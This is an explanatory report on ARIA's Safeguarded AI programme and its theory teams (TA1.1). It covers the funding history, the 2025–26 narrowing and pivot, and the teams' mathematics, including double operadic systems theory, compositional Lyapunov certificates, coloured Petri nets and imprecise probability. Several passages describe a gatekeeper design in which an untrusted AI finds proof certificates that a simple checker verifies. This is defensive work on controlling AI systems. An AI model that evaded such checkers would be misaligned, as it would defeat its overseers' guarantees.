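# The theory teams funded under ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (Technical Area 1.1)

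## What did ARIA fund the theory teams to produce, and how did the plan change?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk research. An Act of Parliament created it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it, and programme directors design and run its programmes, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme, is its attempt to get mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In 2024 ARIA chose 22 projects to work out the theory under Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1) of the programme. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds Creators. Many of the TA1.1 Creators work in logic, probability or category theory. Category theory is the mathematics of objects and the maps between them, and they use it to describe how parts combine. Together, the TA1.1 Creators were to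 write the definition of a new formal language. No public copy of that definition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the plan for writing it changed.

The original aim was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple (usually known as davidad), thought that existing safety tests could not do this job. A test asks a model a finite list of questions, and a clean result gives little confidence about questions the test did not include. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, wanted a stated upper limit on the chance of an unsafe outcome that would hold under every plausible starting condition.

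### World models, specifications and certificates

ARIA suggested balancing an electricity grid as one use in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Suppose an AI controller decides from minute to minute how much power to draw from each battery and power station.

A guarantee about this controller starts with a world model, a formal description of how a system and its surroundings can change over time. For the grid, the model would include the state (each generator's output, each battery's charge and each line's load) and the dynamics (rules for how those quantities change with demand and weather).

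Next comes a specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Dalrymple's example limits the harm for which the controller is to blame. In words:

> P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller, and would not have come to harm had the controller done nothing) < 1/10,000

A storm can black out a town whatever the controller does, and the second half of the condition excludes such blackouts. The specification also refers to events in the world beyond the controller's inputs and outputs, so writing it requires a world model.

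The last link is a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that the system meets its specification, which a simple program can check with little computation. For the grid, it might be a risk score that assigns a number of zero or more to every possible state of the network. Suppose the score is at least 1 in every blackout state and, under the controller, the expected score at the next step is never higher than the current one. Then the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most the score of the grid's starting state. If that score is below 1/10,000, the controller passes. Finding such a score can be very hard, but Dalrymple was happy to leave the search to a powerful, untrusted AI because checking the result only requires checking a one-step condition.

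The weak point is the world model, because a certificate proves something only about the model. If the model leaves out how a heatwave affects power lines, the proof may not hold for the real grid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which must be written in a language that people can read and that is precise enough for a proof checker.

TA1.1 was to define this language. Its syntax is the set of rules for writing expressions, and its semantics are the mathematical objects that those expressions stand for. For example, the expression "Battery B feeds line 4" might stand for a differential equation that links the charge in the battery to the current in the line. Without agreed semantics, a proof about a model has no definite meaning.

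The rest of the programme depended on the theory teams' language, as ARIA explained in its *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) after a two-day workshop in Birmingham in March 2024. One group of teams would implement the language as software (TA1.2), and another would build its user interface (TA1.3). Machine-learning researchers would train AI systems to work in it (TA2), and others would apply it to real problems (TA3). ARIA considered existing languages for digital copies of equipment, such as Modelica, inadequate for probabilistic models of the real world, let alone for proofs about neural controllers.

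### The April 2024 call

On 11 April 2024 ARIA published its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), with a very long wish list. The language should be able to represent many, if not all, of the following:

- Petri nets, in which tokens move between places when events occur
- differential equations, with or without randomness
- Markov processes and games with several players
- hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches
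- probabilistic models and programs, a class in which ARIA included large language models

World models should also be able to combine different kinds of uncertainty. Tomorrow's wind may have a known probability distribution. The date on which a new factory connects to the grid may have no sensible probability, only a range of possibilities, and the call's term for this is nondeterminism. The third kind, partiality, applies to processes that may fail to give any result. ARIA suggested credal sets as a baseline for combining the first two. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions. For example, the modeller might allow the chance of a calm day to be anything from 0.2 to 0.4 instead of fixing it at 0.3, and a guarantee then has to hold across the whole range. Later sections call this imprecise probability.

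ARIA also wanted the language to build large models from small ones. It should combine models as alternative modes of one system (a grid in normal operation and in an emergency) and as systems running side by side that must agree at their boundary (two regions that share a power line). The output of one model should also be able to set the parameters of another, as when a weather model drives a model of demand. The language should be able to state that one model simulates, simplifies or approximates another. It should support at least two kinds of proof certificate and handle neural networks with a hundred million parameters without treating them as black boxes. Finally, ARIA asked for version control in which a small change to one component requires only small changes to the full model and its certificates, so that replacing an electrical transformer does not mean proving the whole grid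 safe again.

Each team was to take on a "plausibly critical" problem rather than deliver all of this. A problem qualified if the best plan for the whole might well require solving it, even if no complete plan existed yet. ARIA said it was not looking for proposals that claimed to meet every objective, and it did not expect any one Creator even to know all the concepts on the list. It reasoned that modellers are split into groups that do not know each other's abstractions, so a community would have to form before a single solution could. That seems fair, but the obvious drawback is that somebody still has to make the solutions to 22 subproblems fit together into one language.

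With that in mind, ARIA set terms that called for Creators to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their abstractions compatible. Twice a year, all the programme's Creators would fill in a confidential peer-review survey. ARIA wanted to know whether other teams were using a Creator's results, whether the Creator was using theirs, how collaborative peers found the Creator, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. ARIA described these measures as an approximation of each team's Shapley value, which in game theory is the average amount a player adds to a group, taken over every order in which the members could join.

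The scientific terms were looser. Applicants had to define their problem partly through formal criteria that could be encoded in a proof assistant such as Lean 4, and compare two or three approaches to it. If the problem turned out to be the wrong one, they could change course after talking to the programme director. All results had to be open, with text under a Creative Commons attribution licence, software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, and any patents covered by a pledge not to use them aggressively.

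The teams were to jointly produce "a single artefact", a dissertation-length definition of the languages for the rest of the programme to use as a reference. ARIA planned to pick one Creator as lead author during its review of Phase 1, the exploratory phase that ran to September 2025. The lead author would deliver the definition in Phase 2, from September 2025 to September 2026.

### Twenty-two awards

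ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but it made 22. Applications closed on 28 May 2024, and ARIA planned to tell applicants the result on 10 July and to sign contracts within eight weeks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, which introduces the teams, is undated but was online by 21 November 2024.

ARIA's project pages do not give the size of individual awards. Spread evenly over 22 projects, £3.5m comes to about £159,000 each, compared with £219,000 to £350,000 for the number of awards ARIA had expected. These averages are a very rough guide, because the £3.5m was a ceiling set before selection and Sam Staton's team of nine at Oxford presumably costs more than a philosopher working alone. For Phase 2, ARIA estimated a budget of £1.9m, a little over half the first-year figure, and existing Creators would have to apply again, so some narrowing was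 planned from the start.

Universities lead 16 of the projects: 13 in the UK, two at Tallinn University of Technology and one at Pisa. Four other organisations lead one project each: Topos Research UK (the British branch of the Topos Institute, a category theory research organisation), the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), the company Hashberg Ltd and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). David Corfield and Matteo Capucci received the other two awards as independent researchers.

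Some people belong to two of the 22 project teams, so some of the collaboration that ARIA wanted to reward existed from the start. Capucci also belongs to the team of Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, which works on a logic for verified machine learning. Alessandro Abate of Oxford leads one project on certificates and belongs to another, led by Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham. Giacobbe also belongs to Hashberg's team. Owen Lynch is on both the Topos and the Staton teams.

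### The narrowing of 2025

The timetable soon put pressure on the theory teams. In February 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £14.2m for three to six software teams. Those building the backend were to start in June by drawing up detailed requirements with the TA1.1 Creators, and ARIA would decide after 12 months whether they should continue. But the definition of the language was not due until September 2026, so the programmers would have had to settle its requirements before it was defined, with 22 teams that each had their own formalism. That would have been a good reason to narrow the theory work, but ARIA has not given it as one.

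One framework, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), was already ahead of the others. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) set out this way of building systems from parts in May 2025. David Jaz Myers leads the Topos project, and Sophie Libkind is on his team. Corfield had put DOTS "at the centre of our approach" in slides from that February, *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025). By August, when 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol, the mathematician John Baez thought that DOTS was likely to play a big role. Baez's earlier work had helped to inspire it, but he had chosen to stay out of the programme. In a comment on his post, *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), Capucci wrote that much of the category theorists' work consisted of combining existing techniques, and that the new part was mostly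 doing all of it at once.

The main account of what happened next is also from Baez. On 20 November 2025, during a week-long programme meeting in Edinburgh, he wrote on his blog that Dalrymple had recently changed the plan. Myers was to have integrated all the teams' formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. Now all but a few teams "have been cut off from the main project", he wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), and could do whatever they wanted. Three strands remained:

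- a "categorical core", software for programming with the concepts of category theory, which Baez thought Amar Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build
- DOTS, under Myers
- example applications, among them software for coloured Petri nets by Jade Master, one of the two leads at GLAIVE

Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026 on how the whole setup works. The deadline matches the end of Phase 2 and the length suits a dissertation, so this is very probably the joint definition from the 2024 call, now with several named authors and far fewer formalisms to reconcile.

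Baez's account is probably right in outline, but the details are less certain. He knows the field well, and Lynch and Master are his former students, but he apologised for any errors and said that he had not talked to enough of the people involved. It is also unclear what "cut off" meant in practice. A team free to do whatever it wants could still have its grant, and may just no longer have to fit its work into the common language.

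There is little public evidence of the thesis. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, a July 2026 paper that Myers co-wrote, still cites the 2025 paper for this theory of systems. So does *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026), an August talk at the Topos Institute. Both came before the deadline, so they provide little evidence about whether it was met. But ARIA's programme page did not mention a finished thesis in November 2026 either. The thesis may be late, or it may be in use inside the programme without a public release.

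### The pivot and the May 2026 thesis

Eight days after Baez's post, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had stopped selecting a team for TA2, the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities TA2 was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without it. ARIA would instead put the effort into TA1, expanding it from a toolkit for physical control systems to one that also covers software, hardware and multi-agent systems. He did not mention any cut to the theory teams.

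Baez's description of a narrower plan and ARIA's description of a broader one can both be true, since a toolkit can serve more uses while relying on fewer mathematical frameworks.

Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director in early 2026. ARIA said at the time that there were "no changes to TA1 Creator contracts, funding, or objectives", and the statement was still on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, in November. The statement is about the handover and does not rule out changes that ARIA had made the previous autumn.

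The new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. In it, Ammann moved the £18m once meant for machine learning to TA1's tools. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made society's resilience the goal instead, with cybersecurity as the first application. She also renumbered the technical areas, so "TA2" now means applications. ARIA had allocated all the money for TA1 by then. The programme runs to the end of 2027.

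Much of the plan for the theory teams stayed the same. Ammann still wanted a common language for modelling that covers discrete and continuous systems and both kinds of uncertainty, with or without known probabilities. She still promised a "reference definition" with formal semantics, rules for composition and a structure that supports version control, but left out its length, lead author and delivery date. She also added a library of results on how models and proofs combine. The programme had committed more firmly to category theory. In 2024 ARIA listed it among several welcome themes and was open to others, but in 2026 Ammann called "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet.

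### What "active" and "closed" mean

By August 2026, ARIA's online project list, *Safeguarded AI*, labelled 15 projects as active and seven as closed.

| Project lead | Institution | Listed status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Oxford | Active |
| Radu Calinescu | York | Active |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Active |
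| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Pisa | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Active |
| Sam Staton | Oxford | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn | Active |
| Alex Kavvos | Bristol | Active |
| Mirco Giacobbe | Birmingham | Active |
| Fernando Rosas | Sussex | Active |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | Manchester | Active |
| Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | Kent | Active |
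| Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | Closed |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Closed |
| Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Closed |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | GLAIVE | Closed |
| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Closed |
| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Closed |

These labels do not match Baez's account. Fifteen active projects is a lot if all but a few teams had left the main project, and ARIA lists as closed a project led by Master, whom Baez named among those staying on. Baez may have been wrong, or the plan may have changed again. Neither is necessarily true, because Baez wrote about who was working on the common language, while the labels apply to projects. Master could have moved to coloured Petri nets under a different contract.

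ARIA does not explain the labels, and each could mean several things. The first grants were to end by September 2025, so a project still active in August 2026 may have won Phase 2 money or received extra time to spend its first grant. A closed project may have finished on schedule, failed to win a renewal or stopped early. ARIA had promised a fresh call for Phase 2, but in December 2026 the only TA1.1 call archived on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, was the one from 2024, so the calls do not show who received Phase 2 money. The August list is also an unreliable guide to the current plan, because ARIA repeated in it the 2024 promise of a single dissertation-length definition, which Ammann's thesis had dropped three months earlier.

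## Which teams work on describing systems built from parts?

Seven of the 22 projects look for ways to describe a large system in terms of its parts. ARIA expected them to produce the following:

| Project lead | Institution | Stated deliverable | Listed status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | A framework for building auditable models, with formal verification and serialisable data formats (formats for storing and exchanging models) | Active |
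| Matteo Capucci | Independent | A logic for comparing specification languages and using them together | Active |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | GLAIVE | A type theory for programming with the concepts of category theory | Closed |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | A syntax and semantics for Petri nets that change mode | Active |
| Nicola Gambino | Manchester | Work on open problems about profunctors, which generalise relations | Active |
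| Alex Kavvos | Bristol | Logics for systems that move between states, with proofs that double as certificates | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Conceptual tools from modal logic, type theory and the study of causality | Active |

Myers and Capucci both started from double categorical systems theory, an early form of DOTS.

### Two water tanks

Modellers using DOTS define their own notion of a system by answering a list of questions: what a system is for their purposes, what its interface is, how interfaces can connect, and what counts as a map from one system to another. Differential equations, automata and circuit diagrams all count as systems, and Libkind and Myers see no need for people to agree on one notion.

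Take a water tank with a pipe at the bottom. The state of the tank is its water level, x. Its interface is whatever the outside world can see or affect. Here that means one output, the level x, and one input, the level a at the far end of the pipe. Water flows towards the lower level at a rate proportional to the difference:

> x′ = −k(x − a)

Here x′ is the rate at which the level changes, and k depends on the pipe. This equation can't be solved until a is specified.

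Wiring settles what a is. Take two identical tanks and feed the output of each into the input of the other, so that a₁ = x₂ and a₂ = x₁. The result is a new system with two variables:

> x₁′ = −k(x₁ − x₂)
>
> x₂′ = k(x₁ − x₂)

In DOTS, the wiring is a mathematical object separate from the tanks, so the same wiring could connect two rooms that exchange heat.

The other operation is a map, which compares two systems. Adding the two equations cancels the right-hand sides, so x₁ + x₂ never changes. The rule that adds the two levels is therefore a map from the two-tank system to a simpler one, with a single variable s and the equation s′ = 0. A map has to be consistent with how the systems change over time, so running the tanks for an hour and then adding the levels must give the same answer as adding the levels and then running the simple system for an hour. If the tanks start at 3 metres and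 1 metre, both give 4 metres. The map doesn't record which tank is fuller, but an engineer who only needs the total can study s alone.

Many other things engineers want to know about a system are also maps. For example, a trajectory is a map from a clock into the system.

### Why a double category?

Category theorists draw both wirings and maps as arrows. But an ordinary category has only one kind of arrow, and any two arrows that meet end to end must combine into a third. "Connect these tanks" and "add up the levels" do not combine this way. A double category separates them by using two kinds of arrow, called loose and tight. *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025) explains that in DOTS, the loose direction is for composition and the tight direction is for behaviour.

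Square cells relate the two directions. Suppose a more detailed model of the first tank also tracks the water's temperature. Temperature does not affect the level, so dropping it is a map from the detailed tank to the plain one. An engineer could wire the detailed tank to the second tank and then drop the temperature, or drop the temperature first and then wire the tanks. Both orders give the same two equations, and a square records that they agree. ARIA's hopes for version control depend on something like this.

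Maps sometimes have to change the interface too. If a pipe connects the second tank to a third, the total in the first two is no longer constant. It changes at the rate k(x₃ − x₂), so the simple system becomes s′ = q, where q is the inflow from outside. The map now has to translate the water levels at the two-tank system's interface into the inflow that the simple system takes as input.

Libkind and Myers say that earlier theories could not do all of this. One tradition used operads, which describe how several parts combine into one whole, but had no maps between systems. Baez and colleagues added maps in 2017, but only between systems with the same interface, which would rule out the map to s′ = q. Kenny Courser's double categories allowed the interface to change, but required each system to have a clean division into inputs and outputs.

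In most of the DOTS paper, Libkind and Myers give general constructions that build the whole double-categorical structure from a small amount of data about a type of system. They do this for systems glued together at ports (such as Petri nets), systems that share variables, and systems that feed outputs into inputs, as the tanks do. The theory is not yet fully double operadic, because they work with a related structure and leave its exact relationship to double operads as a conjecture. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* is a framework paper, so it contains no safety proof for a particular machine.

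Baez reports in *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* that Topos is putting ideas from DOTS into CatColab, a web platform where scientists can build models together. Topos demonstrated CatColab to the rest of the programme in Bristol in August 2025. It is probably the closest public counterpart to the data formats that Topos promised ARIA.

### Certifying the whole from its parts

Topos has made progress on the verification half of what it promised through joint work with Capucci. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, published in April, Capucci and Myers (2026) asked when certificates for the parts of a system can be combined into a certificate for the whole.

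In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer certifies that each part meets a guarantee as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Suppose the tanks' levels update once a minute, with each level moving part of the way towards the other. If both levels are at most 3 metres, each tank's next level lies between them, so it is also at most 3 metres. Each tank's guarantee is the assumption used to certify the other, so if both start below 3 metres, both stay there. The engineer doesn't have to analyse the pair as a whole.

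Capucci and Myers noticed that such a certificate has almost the same mathematical form as the machine it certifies. This lets them treat certified machines as a special kind of machine and reuse the algebra of DOTS. The loose direction of the double category gives the rule that certified parts in a certified wiring make a certified whole. The tight direction gives the rule that a complicated system inherits the certificate of a simpler system it maps to.

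They then extended the idea to stability. A Lyapunov function gives each state a score that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If the score always falls, the system must return to rest. An open system needs a weaker condition, because its surroundings can push the score up. For one tank, with the score x² and the empty tank as the resting point, a little algebra gives:

> rate of change of x² ≤ k·a² − k·x²

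The tank's own behaviour pulls the score down, and the neighbour's level a can push it up. When the two tanks are wired together, the upward and downward terms cancel exactly, so the combined score cannot rise but need not fall. This is correct, because the tanks settle at a shared level and do not empty. If each tank also has a leak that drains it at the rate c·x, the combined score falls at a rate of at least 2c times its value, and the pair is stable.

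Capucci and Myers track this margin with a quantity called slack. Slack adds up as systems are combined, and the whole is certified only if enough of the downward pull remains. Their worked example connects two stable systems in series. Control theorists had already settled that case, so the new part is the general algebra. The stability result needed a separate construction because their main method did not cover it, and they left practical software for later.

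They next hope to certify properties that unfold over time by using supermartingales, random processes whose expected value never rises. This is the subject of Mirco Giacobbe's project. They thank Giacobbe for helpful discussions, so some of the collaboration ARIA wanted seems to be happening. Capucci's goal of a logic that relates many specification languages is broader than anything in this paper. Capucci also works on one such logic, Quantitative Predicate Logic, with another team.

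### Programming with categories

The GLAIVE team wanted programmers to be able to use category theory directly. In most languages, a programmer can write a functor, a rule that carries the objects and maps of one category into another, but the compiler doesn't check that the rule preserves the way maps combine. A type theory is a set of rules for sorting expressions into types, so that a computer can reject expressions that make no sense. GLAIVE planned to develop one that could express functors and several harder constructions faithfully, then use it to develop theorems for the programme.

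The categorical core has a similar purpose. Hadzihasanovic, one of the people Baez expected to build it, has led development of alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant. Alifib may be part of the core, although Hadzihasanovic does not call it that in a post about it in the ARIA SgAI Notebook.

Programs in alifib are diagrams. In an example from the post, the letters a and b are arrows, a word is a row of arrows, and a single rule called "swap" turns "ab" into "ba" wherever it occurs. Starting from "abab", a user can click through "baab" and "baba" to "bbaa". Each click adds a two-dimensional cell to a growing diagram, and the finished diagram is the complete run, with every step checked. In general, a computation on data of dimension n is itself data of dimension n + 1. When alifib evaluates 57 × (12 + 30), it returns a diagram of the whole calculation, with 2394 at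 its edge.

Even when ordinary verification shows that a program is correct, the user may still have to trust the compiler and the machine that run it. In alifib, a small program called the kernel can also check the run itself. Hadzihasanovic has connected the language to AI agents. An agent can propose any step, but the kernel accepts only steps that follow the rules. This is a small-scale version of Dalrymple's division of labour between an untrusted AI and a simple checker. The kernel cannot check whether the rules describe the world well, so the problem of auditing the world model remains.

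The language runs in a browser and its source code is public. A paper on it was under review when Hadzihasanovic wrote the post.

It is less clear how alifib relates to the project's stated deliverable, which ARIA described as Petri nets whose places and events change when a system changes mode. A net might be treated as a diagram, and a change of mode as a rule that rewrites it, but this is a guess because the post does not mention Petri nets.

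### Petri nets with colours, clocks and noise

In an ordinary Petri net, the tokens in a place are all alike, so a net for a complicated system soon becomes very large. Coloured Petri nets attach data, called colours, to the tokens. *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* (Master and Moeller, 2025) gives the example of a vending machine that sells chocolate bars for 25 cents and apples for 75 cents. The net has three places (coins in, food out and coins out) and one transition, or event, called "buy". The colours record which coin or food each token stands for, and which of seven possible ways the purchase goes.

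Master and Moeller proved that a coloured net amounts to a plain net (the syntax) plus an interpretation of it supplied by the colours (the semantics). They also proved that "unfolding" a coloured net into a plain one preserves its processes. The vending machine unfolds into a net with six places and seven transitions, each pairing an original place or transition with a colour. Because the unfolded net can do the same things as the original, analysts can study it with tools for plain nets.

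The programme has since turned to a richer version, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs). Besides colours, an SDCPN has transitions that fire after random delays, and the data on a token can change continuously, with or without random noise. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the National Aerospace Laboratory in the Netherlands to estimate the chance of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation. HASH, which leads work on the programme's user interfaces, explains SDCPNs in a September 2026 post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook.

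HASH's main example is a supplier that delivers liquid nitrogen to a customer's tank. In one version, the supplier sends a refill after the customer has drawn eight units. But nitrogen also boils off, so the tank can run dry before the customer has drawn that much, and then no refill ever comes. A plain Petri net is enough to reveal this flaw. Adding random delays lets the supplier estimate how often a tank runs dry while the tanker is elsewhere. Colours prevent an oxygen tanker from being matched to a nitrogen order, and differential equations describe how pressure builds up in a full tank.

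SDCPNs can already describe the kind of system ARIA cares about, but their extra realism makes them harder to verify. In a plain net with finitely many states, a computer can list them all and prove that a bad one is unreachable. Once a token carries a real number such as a pressure, there are infinitely many states and this method no longer works. HASH can still simulate the net and estimate the probability of rare failures, but an estimate from samples is not a proof certificate. HASH calls formal guarantees for such models an open research problem.

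Two organisations do most of the publicly described work on SDCPNs in the programme. HASH builds Petrinaut, an open-source tool for drawing and simulating them. Jade Master's organisation, Coherence Research, works on the theory, according to Master's Manifund funding request, *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*. ARIA is the main funder, and Master puts its contribution at £279,000. Master asked for more because ARIA pays in arrears, which left the team short of cash, and because the contract lasted only a year.

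The request also explains how GLAIVE's project can be listed as closed while its co-leader, Master, still works for ARIA. Master set up GLAIVE as a spin-off for Phase 1, then continued in the Safeguarded AI programme through Coherence Research. GLAIVE now has a two-year grant from Renaissance Philanthropy to study machine-generated proofs.

Master later reported that the team had developed a first method for checking SDCPNs, based on random sampling, and that Petrinaut was using it. ARIA has kept the team on for Phase 3. The plans include a temporal logic for safety specifications, and theorems about combining nets that should help with the explosion in the number of states. Master expects the theory to be unfinished when the programme ends in November 2027.

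### Profunctors, event structures and philosophy

Gambino's project is the most purely mathematical of the seven. A relation between two sets either holds or doesn't hold for each pair of elements, for example whether a train runs from one town to another. A profunctor assigns a set to each pair, such as all the routes between the two towns, in a way that fits with the maps on either side. Profunctors are closely related to the foundations of DOTS, because the "modules" in which Libkind and Myers collect their systems are a double-categorical version of the same idea. Gambino planned to study how to combine profunctor-like structures when operations have several inputs, and how to differentiate certain functors that resemble power series.

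Kavvos began with Kripke semantics, the standard way to interpret statements about what is possible or necessary. For example, "a blackout is possible" is true in a given state of a power grid if the grid can get from that state to a blackout. The usual version records only whether one state can lead to another, while Kavvos's two-dimensional version also keeps evidence of how it can, so that a proof can serve as a certificate.

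ARIA now lists the project as "Event Structures as World Models". An event structure is a set of events with a record of which depend on others and which exclude each other. For example, a circuit breaker trips only after a fault, and a repair crew that drives north cannot also drive south. ARIA has not explained the new title, but its terms allowed projects to change direction.

The change may bring Kavvos closer to the Petri net work. Computer scientists have long turned Petri nets into event structures by listing every firing that could occur and what it depends on. This is also called unfolding, but it is a different operation from removing colours. *Universal Properties of Petri Net Unfoldings* (2026) cites Dalrymple's 2024 thesis.

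Corfield, a philosopher, has the looser brief of developing concepts that the other teams can use. One theme in Corfield's slides is emergence. Two connected Petri nets can reach some states only by passing tokens back and forth, so knowing what each net can do on its own is not enough to predict what the pair can do. Corfield expects the mathematics of double categories to measure how far such predictions fall short. In February 2025, Corfield was also working on how the philosopher Charles Peirce's modes of inference relate to one another.

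### Should category theorists take part?

Baez decided to stay out of the programme, which fits his general reluctance to work on AI. In *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, February 2025), he wrote that he instinctively dislikes hot topics and that people mainly use AI to make the rich and powerful more so. In the comments, the mathematician Tom Leinster was suspicious of ARIA because of its apparent links to the military and intelligence world. Corfield replied that nothing about the programme had given cause for concern.

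Baez's deeper worry is that the methods of category theory are so general that nobody can confine them to good uses, and he had seen this happen with his own work. His ways of combining open systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, fed into DOTS. When a reader asked about his mixed feelings in August 2025, he said he was torn between steering powerful mathematics towards good ends and leaving it alone. He did not want to develop it and let history decide, because that would mean avoiding responsibility for the consequences. The following month, in a discussion titled *Category Theory is Being Co-Opted* (Baez, 2025), he said he felt big business and the military were taking over the field.

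Baez's objection to Safeguarded AI itself is mild. He agreed that category theorists do less harm on average by making AI safer than by making it more powerful, and he was glad that ARIA was paying for the safety work. But he pointed out that they could also work on something else, such as epidemics or biodiversity.

Capucci replied that the programme is really "next-gen control theory", with uses such as balancing electricity grids, which is very important for the move to clean energy. Capucci accepted that people could misuse the results but expected more good than harm. Capucci argued that category theorists work too abstractly ever to rule out harmful applications, and that retreating to an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society has given them. In Capucci's view, they should promote good applications and be politically active.

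Baez and Capucci agree that the mathematics can serve almost any purpose. Baez stayed out of the programme and his ideas went into it anyway, which seems to support Capucci on the narrower question of whether staying out helps. It is a weaker answer to Baez's point about responsibility. Political activity is a weak safeguard if, as Capucci concedes, the people who create the mathematics cannot control what others do with it.

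## Which teams work on probability and on programs with uncertain outcomes?

Eight of the 22 projects deal with uncertainty, either in models of the world or in programs that make random choices. ARIA expected them to produce the following:

| Project lead | Institution | Stated deliverable | Listed status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohad Kammar | Edinburgh | A calculus based on quasi-Borel spaces, with a syntax that suits type-checking and versioning | Closed |
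| Sam Staton | Oxford | Foundations for imprecise probability, stochastic dynamics and version control | Active |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | Complete sets of equations for diagrams of probabilistic processes | Closed |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | Graphical specification languages that combine probability with first-order logic | Active |
| Filippo Bonchi | Pisa | A theory of distances between the behaviours of systems, with ways to bound them | Active |
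| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | An extension of Outcome Logic to randomness and concurrency | Closed |
| Nobuko Yoshida | Oxford | Probabilistic session types, which check that communicating components follow a protocol | Closed |
| Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | Kent | A type system that bounds the cost of probabilistic programs | Active |

Suppose two components of a power grid each have a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so both components fail with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.0009. But if nobody knows how the failures are related, the upper bound is 0.03, more than thirty times higher, because a single cause might bring down both components. A language for combining models therefore has to record which case holds.

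Staton's and Yoshida's teams have published papers that credit ARIA. None of the other six teams has a paper from 2025 or 2026 that is confirmed as ARIA-funded. Most have related publications, but other funders may have paid for that work.

### Naming the unknowns

Staton's team works on imprecise probability, using the sets of distributions that ARIA's call had suggested as a baseline. In *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024), team members Liell-Cock and Staton wanted to combine such sets as easily as programmers combine pieces of code. Their small language has two sources of uncertainty, a fair coin and an urn of balls marked "true" and "false" in unknown proportions.

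Their main example can be restated with pumps. A fair coin decides which of two pumps runs today, and each pump has an unknown chance of failing. If both came from the same batch, they might have the same unknown chance. "Pump A fails today" and "pump B fails today" are then equally likely, whatever that chance is. If each pump has its own unknown chance, A could be perfect and B useless, so this model allows more probability distributions than the one with a shared chance.

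Earlier approaches represented each program by its set of possible distributions. Liell-Cock and Staton showed that this loses information. They asked for two rules that most programmers would take for granted:

- Steps that do not affect each other can swap places, and a step whose result goes unused can be deleted.
- A step that appears in both branches of an if-then-else can move in front of it.

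Using these rules and a change of variable name, they turned the shared-unknown program into the separate-unknowns program in six steps. Any language that satisfies the rules must therefore treat the two programs as equal, although they describe different risks. The problem arises when the draw from the urn moves into both branches, because it then appears twice and nothing shows whether both draws come from the same urn.

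They name each unknown. Two draws named a₁ come from the same urn, while draws named a₁ and a₂ come from different urns. A program then stands for a function that takes a true-or-false value for each name and returns an ordinary probability distribution. With names, both rules hold and the two pump models stay distinct.

Liell-Cock and Staton proved that combining programs this way never gives wider bounds than the older method and sometimes gives tighter ones. They also proved that the names distinguish programs only where necessary, because treating any more programs as equal would either merge different sets of distributions or break one of the rules.

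They later turned the theory into software. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a language embedded in the programming language Haskell. The names of a program's unknowns are part of its type. If a modeller runs two submodels in sequence and both use the same name for an unknown, the compiler reports an error, and the modeller has to rename one.

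This solves part of the two-component problem, because it makes clear whether the two failure rates are the same unknown quantity. It does not show whether the failures have a common cause. Separate coin flips in IMP are independent, so a modeller who suspects that a storm could disable both components has to include the storm in the model.

Computing the bounds can take many calculations. In one example, a robot needs two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so its chance of arriving is between 0.36 and 0.81. IMP finds such ranges by trying every combination of the unknowns' extreme values, which takes 2ᵏ calculations for k unknowns, or about a billion for 30. IMP also has a gradient search, which is faster but can miss the true extreme.

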